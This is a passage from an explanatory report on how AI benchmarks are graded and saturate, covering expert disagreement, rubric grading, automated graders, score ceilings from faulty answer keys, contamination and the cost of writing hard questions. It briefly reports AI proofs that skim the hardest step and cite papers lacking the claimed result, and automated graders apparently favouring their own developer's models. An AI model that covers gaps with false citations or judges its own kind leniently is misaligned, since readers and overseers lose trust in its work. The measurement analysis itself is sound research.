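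Both percentages are rough. The lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 labels, and people who know that an answer is right may read its derivation less critically. In a pilot with six annotators and 18 solutions, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error.

In mathematics, there can be a large gap between how often a model gets the right answer and how often it also gives a correct proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had judges read the proofs in solutions that reached the correct final answer to competition problems. OpenAI's o3 gave a correct proof for only 59.5% of its correct answers. A benchmark that checked only final answers would have rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about equal to o3, but Gemini lost only 8% of its accuracy when a proof was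 also required.

The models in the mathematics study are older than those in the physics study, but they were also marked differently. The mathematics judges could fail a proof for leaving out too much. In the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues counted a missing justification as an error only if the claim was false. A model that makes true claims without justifying them would therefore do well under the physics rule and badly under the mathematics one.

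### Grading by rubric

A rubric divides the judgement of a long answer into smaller ones. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, is a large example. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares its own medical benchmark with HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 for each. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, a criterion states something that a response should or should not contain and carries a positive or negative number of points. A grader marks each criterion "met" or "not met", and the score is

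points earned on the criteria met / total points available from the positive criteria

Suppose a rubric gives 7 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking about current medication, and takes away 5 for suggesting an unsafe dose. A response that only advises emergency care and suggests an unsafe dose earns 2 points out of 10.

The physicians apply their knowledge when they write the criteria, so a response earns no credit for a correct and useful point that none of them thought of. A rubric therefore still has some of the limits of an answer key. The choice of rubric can also determine the score. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people trained in grading business-school cases marked the same responses. On one case they used different rubrics, and their scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

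In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this problem for university-level proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted a rubric for each of 272 problems, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked it, and human experts revised it until it matched how they would grade. Forty-eight experts then graded more than 1,300 proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.25 meant a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 meant a flaw in the exposition. They gave full credit to valid proofs that used a different approach from the reference solution. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

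HealthBench normally uses GPT-4.1 as its grader. To check it, 186 of the physicians graded 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. Most cases had two graders. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Little of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations would therefore reduce disagreement only a little, because this effect explains about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

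One expert's standards affect a score far more when the panel is small. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health from 1 to 5. One expert gave 332 of 360 responses a 2 for setting suitable boundaries, while another gave 3s, 4s and 5s. Each may have consistently applied a defensible clinical view, but the system's score would depend heavily on which of them the benchmark's makers had hired.

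### Grading by blind comparison

Graders can also skip the criteria and choose the better of two pieces of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional tasks, used this method. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from 44 occupations, along with their own finished work. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation saw the request and reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt against the human's work.

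A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties the human baseline. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that this measure has no upper limit, because work from stronger models could later replace the human baseline.

To measure agreement, they scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same deliverable, agreement is

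A = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

averaged over all pairs of graders. One vote for the model and one for a tie therefore count as half an agreement. The experts' average was 70.8%. Two people tossing coins would get 50%.

The comparison was not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders who recognised these habits could have let their opinion of the company, or of AI in general, affect their grades.

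### How disagreement limits a score

Agreement rates from different studies are not directly comparable, because chance agreement is higher for some judgements than for others. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked scientists to rate individual criticisms from peer reviews. Pairs of scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time. But they judged most criticisms correct, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common adjustment for chance agreement, is (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. In this study it was 0.28.

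The table gives Kim and colleagues' own kappa and, where the published rates allow it, a rough calculation for the others.

| Study | Work graded by more than one expert | Decision | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | About 10% of 5,062 competition proofs | Proof correct or not | 90.4% | About 0.8 |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 18 physics solutions | Any error or none | 85.9% | Not available |
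| Kim and colleagues | 908 criticisms of papers | Criticism correct or not | 85.8% | 0.28 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 29,511 HealthBench cases | Criterion met or not | 77.5% | About 0.36 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 208 GDPval tasks | Model's or human's work better | 70.8% | At most 0.42 |

Experts agree most on whether a competition proof is correct, where each step either follows or doesn't. They agree less when they have to weigh accuracy against completeness, tone or usefulness. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists agreed only 59.9% of the time on how significant a criticism was.

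Dekoninck and colleagues estimate the judges' error rate from how often they agree, assuming that every proof has one right verdict and that judges err independently. If each judge is wrong with probability p, two judges agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². Agreement of 90.4% then means that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. The same formula gives an error rate of 18% for GDPval's 70.8% agreement.

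Independent errors of that size would pull results towards 50%, but they would not make a weaker system look better than a human expert. A system that deserved to win 60% of comparisons would win about 56%, because graders would wrongly reject some of its better answers and wrongly prefer some of its worse ones. With more comparisons, evaluators could still reliably tell which was better.

A taste that graders share is harder to deal with. Suppose a system and a human expert are equally good. In 80% of comparisons, graders decide on substance, and the system wins half. In the other 20%, they see no difference in substance and choose the better-looking document, which is the system's three times out of four. The system then wins 55% overall (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 75%). Running ten thousand comparisons would make the 55% more precise but wouldn't show whether the system's lead came from substance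 or appearance. A 70% agreement rate between graders wouldn't show this either, since it is consistent with both.

In GDPval, graders liked Claude Opus 4.1 particularly for formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 for accuracy, meaning careful calculation and attention to instructions. Claude came first. Patwardhan and colleagues also raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points with a prompt that told it to check its deliverables for correctness, look at the rendered pages and avoid odd characters and wordiness. An employer may well care about layout, so rewarding it isn't necessarily a fault in the test. But a client who needs accurate figures cannot tell from a win rate how often they are right.

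Grading gets harder as systems improve, because graders find it hardest to agree when a system's work is nearly equal to an expert's. GDPval's experts agreed most on the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. HealthBench has a similar pattern. Physicians split on only 1.9% of cases for responses that nearly all of them passed, but on 38.5% for responses with a pass rate below half. This is partly because the same votes measure both quality and disagreement, although a smaller effect remained after Borgohain and Mariathas adjusted for this.

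### Whether graders can recognise work better than their own

Since following an argument is easier than finding one, defenders of expert grading can reply that experts could grade systems somewhat better than themselves.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten research problems to four AI systems and sent the 39 anonymised solutions to 30 specialists. Two or three referees graded each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. One system solved a problem about random differential equations by a method the human authors had not used, which impressed the referees. On a problem about weighted sums of coin tosses, another system proved an apparently new inequality for a family of probabilities. All three referees saw the value of this result, but also noticed that the system had missed a link to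 a known conjecture that would have taken it further.

Kim and colleagues' results are weaker support because the AI and human reviewers followed different rules. In the study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers for correctness, significance and evidence. On a composite of the three, a reviewing agent based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, so the scientists were clearly willing to rate an AI system above their peers. But the AI reviewers could raise at most five points per paper and had to attach supporting quotations, while human reviewers raised about nine on average and did not use that template. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. Their lead came from significance and evidence, which the format favours.

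Graders can fail to recognize a flawed answer when they accept a step without checking it. Abouzaid and colleagues' referees often found AI solutions that proved the routine parts in meticulous detail but skimmed over the hardest step, calling it standard or citing a paper that did not contain the result. In one case the referees rejected a solution after constructing a counterexample to a supposedly known lemma. They were specialists who had gathered for two days to do this work, and a less expert or busier reader could easily have trusted the citation.

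Most of Dekoninck and colleagues' judges were former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet most disagreements between judges arose because one had overlooked an error. If both judges overlook the same error, they agree, so the 5% estimate leaves out the most persuasive mistakes. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included an admission that the model could not solve the problem.

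Even a low rate of missed errors matters on hard problems. Suppose a system submits 100 proofs, 10 of which are sound, and graders accept all the sound ones and one in ten of the unsound ones. They will accept 19 proofs, nine of them unsound.

A patient reader can check every step of a proof, but can't fully judge a treatment plan or a financial forecast by reading it, because its quality depends partly on what happens later. A grader who prefers the plan they would have written themselves may mark down a better one, and no one could tell from the text alone which was better.

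### Automated graders

Expert time is expensive, so benchmark makers often have a model grade the answers and then compare a sample of its judgements with those of experts. Patwardhan and colleagues' automated grader agreed with GDPval's experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less than the experts agreed with each other. The grader was based on GPT-5, and it agreed with experts less often when grading capable OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own work. A different automated grader, described in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons on GDPval tasks. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be from about 55% to 84%.

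On HealthBench, GPT-4.1's grades agreed with physicians' grades about as well as physicians' grades agreed with each other. Its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies "met" and "not met", was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 responses and reported 0.707.

The results for proofs vary more. GPT-5 agreed with Dekoninck and colleagues' judges on 89.3% of proofs, or 90.8% when it voted over five attempts, which is as good as a second judge. But Gonzalez and colleagues found that several automated judges graded university-level proofs too generously. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while experts passed 67.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave average scores up to 0.18 higher than the experts' on a 0-to-1 scale.

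An automated grader could rank models correctly while misjudging many individual proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between automated and expert grades, but these compare the average grades of 14 models, and the paper recommends keeping human checks for individual grades. In *QED* (2026), an automated verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts then accepted all 17. That is encouraging, but a verifier whose acceptances were wrong 16% of the time would still have a 5% chance of being right on all 17.

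All these figures are calculated as if the experts' verdicts were correct, so they can understate the accuracy of a very good grader. If GDPval's experts are each wrong 18% of the time, a perfect automated grader would agree with them on only 82% of comparisons. A grader that copied the experts' shared preference for attractive slides could score higher.

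## What a score means near the top of the scale

A system that answers every question correctly can score well below 100%, because it gets no credit where the answer key is wrong. To interpret a high score, a reader needs to know what score a fully correct system would get.

### The highest score a perfect solver can expect

Let e be the share of items with a key error, p the chance that a system answers a sound item correctly, and m the chance that it matches a wrong key. Its expected score is

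(1 − e)p + em

For a perfect solver p = 1, so the *score ceiling* is 1 − e(1 − m). If 10% of the answer keys are wrong (e = 0.1) and the solver matches 2% of those (m = 0.02), the ceiling is 90.2%. Several excellent systems could level off around 90% on such a test because of the wrong keys. A grader that rejects right answers lowers the ceiling further.

Solving the equation for p gives (S − em) / (1 − e), which estimates ability on sound items from a published score S. This estimate can be checked on FrontierMath, because GPT-5.4 Pro took both the original and corrected versions. On the original, it scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, where the error rate was 43%, and 38% on Tier 4, where the error rate was 38%. With m at 2%, the equation gives estimates of 86% and 60% on sound problems. The model scored 82% and 59% on the corrected version. The comparison assumes that the faulty problems were about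 as hard as the others once Epoch AI had fixed them, which seems to have been roughly true.

The ceiling on the original Tiers 1–3 was about 58%, so a score of 50% was close to the maximum, though it looked like the halfway mark. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that all runs combined had solved 57% of the problems. GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs, but only one of those was a problem no other system had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system tested with a web search tool, solved 14 that no other system had. Repeated attempts can raise the combined total slightly above the ceiling, since each is another chance to match a wrong answer key, but the models probably had few points left to gain.

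By the same arithmetic, if about 26% of HLE's keys are faulty, as the audits suggest, a perfect solver who matched 2% of the faulty keys would score about 75%. The models in Zhai and colleagues' study matched the original key on 8% to 20% of the changed questions. A perfect solver who matched 20% of the faulty keys would score about 79%. To score 90% on the original HLE, a system would have to match at least three-fifths of them, which would be good evidence that it had learned them.

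### How much each answer tells

Exam designers use item response theory to estimate a candidate's ability and each question's difficulty on a single scale. In its basic form, a system of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ))

When ability (θ) equals an item's difficulty, the probability of a correct response (P) is 50%. An item's *information*, the amount by which one response narrows the estimate of θ, is proportional to P(1 − P), so a predictable response changes the estimate very little.

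| Chance of solving the item | P(1 − P) | Compared with an item solved half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 100% |
| 75% | 0.188 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.090 | 36% |
| 97.6% | 0.023 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4% |

An item that a system solves 97.6% of the time gives an evaluator about a tenth as much information as one it solves half the time. Forty-one of these easy items give about as much information as four of the harder ones, and an evaluator would need about 440 of them to match the precision of 41 harder ones. If the easy items vary in difficulty around the same average, they give even less information.

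The formula is symmetrical, so a set on which every model scores 2% is as uninformative as one on which every model scores 98%. Scores on FrontierMath and HLE began near the bottom of the scale, rose through a useful middle range as models improved, and have since reached different points.

An item with a wrong answer key gives almost no information about any system, because the result hardly depends on ability. Fuller versions of the theory estimate how sharply each item separates strong systems from weak ones. For an item with a wrong key, this estimate tends to be near zero, or negative if weak systems match the key more often than strong ones do. Auditors can check items with such estimates first.

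### Sampling error on a small set

The corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems, of which Epoch AI has published two, leaving 41 for private testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the model. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), gives a more exact figure of 97.6%, which is consistent with 40 correct answers out of 41.

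If the 41 problems were a random sample of problems of this kind, the 95% interval for Astra's success rate would run from about 87% to over 99%. The score is therefore consistent with failing about one problem in eight or fewer than one in a hundred, a difference that would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to rely on the system's answers.

量子位 reports 90.2% for Claude Fable 5, which is consistent with 37 of 41 problems. If Astra solved those 37 and three more, the two systems differ on three problems. Three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time, so that lead could be luck. Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved about 34 of 41, by at least six problems. Six tosses all land the same way only 3% of the time, so that lead is harder to explain by luck.

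Results also vary from run to run. In an earlier comparison on the original Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% both in the ChatGPT web app and through Epoch AI's usual test software. It solved six problems in each run, but not the same six, and eight different problems across the two runs. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was one problem, which Epoch AI described as not statistically significant.

Larger problem sets give narrower intervals. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 295 problems, ten of them public. A score of 87% on the other 285 has a 95% interval from about 83% to 90%.

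### Scores since launch

Scores from before and after Epoch AI's June 2026 correction of FrontierMath are not comparable unless the same model took both versions.

| Model | Tiers 1–3, original | Tiers 1–3, corrected | Tier 4, original | Tier 4, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | Under 2% | – | About 5% | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | – | – | 13% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 19% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | – | – | 31% | – |
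| GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 82% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | – | About 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | – | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 87% | – | 88–90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 97.6% |

The January 2026 figures for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives GPT-5.5's score and Epoch AI's own results for Fable 5. Fable 5's Tier 4 score is given as a range because the two reports differ by one problem.

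Combining the two Tier 4 columns would show a rise of 37 points from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5, of which about 21 come from the correction and about 16 from the newer model. Even so, scores rose quickly. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, all models together had solved three of its problems, using correct assumptions that they had not properly justified. Epoch AI once said on its website that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. According to 量子位, Astra solved the last unsolved problem in September 2026, and Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI's changelogs for both corrected sets show no changes after the June release.

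GPQA scores neared the top of the scale earlier. GPT-4 scored 39% when the set was released in November 2023, and by the end of 2025 developers were reporting scores above 90% on the Diamond subset. Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of 92% has a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 95%, which covers most of the differences between leading models.

HLE still separates models. Leading systems scored below 10% at its launch in January 2025. A year later, the best model in Zhai and colleagues' study scored 40.4% with the original answer key, but it answered only the text-only questions, so that score isn't directly comparable with the launch scores. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reports a 5-point gain on HLE between two models released a week apart. Even on the roughly 2,150 text-only questions, a score near the middle of the scale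 has a standard error of about one point, so chance would rarely produce a 5-point gap.

noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that Astra came last on HLE in the results OpenAI published with the model, which is odd for a system that nearly completed Tier 4. Wrong answer keys could be distorting the ranking, or the model could be weaker outside mathematics. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, gives some support to the second explanation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra leads the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Astra also has a record score of 170 in mathematics, but it trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. The lead on such indices keeps changing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable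 5.2 has passed Gemini 4 Carbon on another index, with a score of 65.

### A study of 60 benchmarks

When Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, AI systems had solved every problem at least once, counting all models and runs together. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead compares models with each other, and defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, the benchmark has *stagnated*, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

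They measure this with an index based on the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and near 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 text-based benchmarks examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which counts as high saturation.

That count depends on an unusual choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who calculate the standard error as if a test of n items had only √n, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. In Zhai and colleagues' text-only HLE results, the top five models scored between 30.0% and 40.4%. That gap is about seven standard errors under the ordinary calculation but only about one in the index, which gives HLE a score of 0.33, a moderate level of saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full n, the benchmarks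 kept nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same category. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore much more dependable than the count of 29.

The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It doesn't always match Epoch AI's use of "saturation" either. For the five models with corrected Tier 4 scores in the table above, the index is low, at about 0.03, because GPT-5.4 Pro scored so far below Astra. Adding other recent models would probably raise it. Tier 4 can still distinguish GPT-5.4 Pro from the stronger Astra, but has almost no room left to measure improvement beyond Astra.

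Akhtar and colleagues then looked for features that slow saturation. Age and size had the most consistent associations. Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows. But larger tests also have a real advantage, since more items make smaller differences detectable.

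Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. The crowdsourced ones were older on average, so the study can't fully separate the effects of curation and age. Multilingual tests also seemed more durable until the researchers accounted for their age. Asking for free responses instead of multiple-choice answers made no clear difference.

Keeping the questions private did not prevent saturation either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show much. Specialists wrote Tier 4 and Epoch AI kept nearly all of it private, yet scores on it rose from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. The study suggests updating benchmarks regularly, as with Dynabench, whose makers keep collecting questions that current models get wrong. Selecting questions this way also favours those whose answer keys are wrong, so updates may keep a benchmark useful for longer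 but introduce more errors.

### Telling saturation from contamination and key errors

*Contamination* means that test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Contamination raises a score and errors in the answer key lower it, so a test with both problems can produce a plausible score by accident.

The most direct evidence of contamination is a higher score on items a developer could have seen than on comparable items it couldn't. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the original Tiers 1–3, and Epoch AI held back the other 53. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those held back. But on Tier 4, it solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 it couldn't. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. If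 OpenAI had trained on the answers, one would expect higher scores on the problems it could see in both Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4, although the small Tier 4 samples could hide a modest advantage.

Scores from OpenAI's competitors are stronger evidence because no other company had access to those solutions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 still reached 88–90% on the corrected Tier 4, which contamination through OpenAI's access can't explain.

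Evaluators can also write new items. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model had encountered those vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra's score fell to 39%, according to noze. Such a large drop casts doubt on the 100%, but the newer vulnerabilities may simply be harder to exploit. Testing an older model that had seen neither set would help distinguish contamination from difficulty. If it did equally well on both, contamination would be the better explanation for Astra's drop.

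When a benchmark's answer key contains errors, strong systems fail the same items, often by giving the same answer, and their scores jump when someone corrects the key. GPT-5.4 Pro's jump on FrontierMath fits this pattern.

If systems have reached the top of the scale through ability, they should do nearly as well on new items of the same kind, and their few failures should fall on different items from run to run. Results on the corrected Tier 4 fit this explanation better than the alternatives. At least one AI system has reproduced each answer key, so wrong keys are unlikely to be holding scores down, unless the correction wrongly changed a few to match the models' answers.

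A model can solve a private problem by a route the problem's author didn't intend. GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to solve one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. This isn't contamination in the usual sense, because the problem itself was not public and Epoch AI allows models to look up papers, but it changes what we can infer about the system from the point it earned. The last Tier 4 problem to be solved is a more encouraging case. According to 量子位, Jay Pantone, who wrote it, said that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, and that Astra's solution was close to his own.

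### Whether a saturated test still holds information

When every leading system gets the same items right, their scores no longer distinguish them, but the steps they take to reach the answers might. One system may go straight to the answer while another tries several bad approaches first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested whether such differences predict performance on harder items.

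The researchers recreated the problem with past models. They grouped models by the half-year in which they were released and used each group to make predictions about the next. The main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, with seven or eight earlier models as references for each period. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The researchers then used item response theory to measure each new model's ability on the remaining, harder items.

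The prediction methods used only transcripts in which a model had correctly solved a saturated item. A transcript includes the model's reasoning, messages and tool use. Since every answer was right, any useful signal had to come from how the model reached it. In the most successful method, *pairwise judging*, an AI judge compared two models' transcripts. The researchers then used the reference models, whose abilities they already knew, to convert the judge's verdicts into ability estimates. Other methods scored each transcript on its own or used features such as its length.

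The baseline assigned every new model the average ability of the earlier group. Its mean squared error was 1.37, compared with 0.26 for pairwise judging. The other methods had errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none was significantly better than the baseline overall.

Squaring the errors makes the improvement look larger than it is. On the ability scale, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.3. In the basic form of item response theory, an error of 0.5 would turn a true 50% chance of solving an item into a prediction of 38% or 62%. The baseline is also easy to beat because it assumes that models don't improve from one half-year to the next. A baseline that added the usual six months of progress would be a harder test.

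By subject, the improvement was significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where models work through many steps with tools. Hiding the models' reasoning roughly tripled the error in coding, science and cybersecurity. This could limit the method's use, because companies often withhold the reasoning of their best models. Even with the reasoning hidden, pairwise judging beat the baseline in coding for all six closed models the researchers tried, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

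The method was less reliable for earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested. The worst failure came in early 2025 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The judge had only older kinds of model for reference. In mathematics, its squared error was 0.24 for the three new models that weren't reasoning models and 6.20 for the five that were.

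The judge underestimated all five models, by 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability. In the basic form of the theory, an error of that size means predicting a 5% to 11% chance of success on a problem the model would solve half the time. Hiding the reasoning text cut the error only to 3.37, so the extra length did not fully explain it. The relationship between how a model worked and what it could do had changed, and the older transcripts contained no evidence of that change. The researchers discovered the failure because they could check the predictions against harder items with reliable answers. An evaluator whose hardest test is already saturated would not have such items.

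## Why harder questions cost more to write and check

Replacing a saturated benchmark means paying specialists to write harder questions, and much of the money goes on drafts that never enter the finished set. The expected cost of one question in the finished set is

C = a/(fq) + (s + r)/q + k

where a is the author's pay for one draft, f is the share of drafts that current models fail, and q is the share of the remaining drafts that reviewers accept. Independent solving costs s per draft, review costs r, and k is the average cost of later corrections.

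Suppose a draft takes two hours to write at $100 an hour. Each draft that models answer incorrectly then costs $200 to solve and $50 to review, and each accepted question costs $50 to correct. If models answer 40% of drafts incorrectly and reviewers accept half of those, a finished question costs $1,550. If better models answer only 10% incorrectly, it costs $4,550 at the same pay and working speed.

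### What the three sets cost

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which estimates what correct answers cost from models and from people, reports that GPQA's makers paid specialists about $100 an hour to write and validate questions. Skilled outsiders each spent over 30 to 35 minutes on a question, so three of them spent more than an hour and a half. If the author needs two hours, two specialist validators need one hour each, and the outsiders' time is counted at the same rate, a question costs about $560. Only 198 of the 546 questions qualified for the Diamond subset, so on these assumptions each Diamond question cost about $1,500.

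HLE's organisers relied much more on goodwill. Their $500,000 prize pool comes to $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, but most questions earned their authors only co-authorship. The organisers logged 28 attempts and sent about five drafts to reviewers for every public question. With one to three reviews of three to five minutes each, that is between 16 and 78 minutes of first-round reviewing per public question. (These ratios are slightly high, because some accepted questions went into the private set.)

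Paying two specialists at GPQA's rate to spend an hour each on every public question would have cost another $500,000, as much as the whole prize pool. The organisers did some of this checking later. Phan and colleagues describe two audits of 300 questions each, in which authors could answer the reviewers' objections, and a manual review of thousands of late submissions. They don't report what any of this cost.

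Neither Besiroglu and colleagues nor Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the fees paid to problem writers for FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 or the value of OpenAI's contract. The cost of having specialists solve the problems independently can be roughly estimated from the hours they need. If a problem takes a day, paying one specialist to solve it costs $800 at GPQA's rate, or $240,000 for 300 problems.

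Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports a reward of $7,500 for each Tier 4 problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. If all 50 original problems earned it, the rewards came to $375,000, before travel, judging and staff. At the two-day symposium, 30 mathematicians found ten questions that the model could not solve. That is six person-days per question, worth about $4,800 at $100 an hour, not counting the time participants spent preparing problems beforehand.

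Some of that time produced no questions for the benchmark. Ken Ono, a mathematician who helped lead the meeting, posed what he considered a good PhD-level problem, one that experts would recognise as an open question in number theory. o4-mini looked up the literature, tried a simpler version and solved the problem in about ten minutes.

In its 2026 corrections, Epoch AI removed seven Tier 4 problems, which raised the reward money per remaining problem from $7,500 to about $8,700. It has not published the cost of reviewing all 350 problems. If each of the 135 corrections took a specialist one day, they would have cost about $108,000 at GPQA's rate.

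Measuring a human baseline adds to the expense. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* offered $150 per participant and a $10,000 prize pool for four and a half hours of work. The guaranteed pay was $33 an hour, a third of GPQA's rate. Participants could attempt only a few problems in that time, since each normally takes hours.

### Higher prices and shorter lives

Tier 4 reached saturation about 14 months after its launch. Over that period, $375,000 in rewards comes to about $26,800 a month. A higher price per problem and a shorter life multiply each other:

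| Reward per problem | Months until saturation | Monthly cost of 50 problems |
|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | 14 | $26,800 |
| $7,500 | 7 | $53,600 |
| $15,000 | 14 | $53,600 |
| $15,000 | 7 | $107,100 |

The real monthly cost was higher because the rewards were only part of the expense and the original answer key was wrong for many problems. The corrected version of Tier 4 lasted only about three months before models saturated it, so the repairs came late in its useful life. A saturated set still has some value for comparing weaker or cheaper models.

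HLE has been more economical on this measure. It still separates leading models after 21 months, so its prize money works out to about $24,000 a month for 50 times as many questions. But wrong answer keys may have kept it useful longer by holding scores down, and its authors donated most of their time.

Hard questions also cost more to run models on. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether models can write advanced mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Running nine models on its 341 tasks cost $125,606. The 125 tasks that at most one model solved made up 37% of the tasks but accounted for 52% of the cost. Nearly a quarter of the total was spent on 59 tasks that no model solved, which therefore did not help distinguish the models.

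### Esposito and Zhang's model

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out an economic model of why good benchmarks are scarce. A system's score s depends on its true quality q and two kinds of error:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

The term ξ is systematic bias, for example from contamination, and ε is random noise. B is the benchmark's *validity*, here meaning how well its items separate the best systems. Halving B doubles the noise and quadruples its variance.

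Each item j adds to validity according to its difficulty:

B = sum over items of wⱼ × φ(θⱼ − c) × (1 − zⱼ)

wⱼ is the item's weight, θⱼ is its difficulty, and c is the ability of the best systems. The function φ peaks when difficulty equals ability and falls on either side, much like P(1 − P) in item response theory. The last factor accounts for exposure, so an item that developers have half learned to exploit (z = 0.5) counts half as much as a fresh one. The formula has no factor for a wrong answer key, which would reduce an item's contribution in the same way.

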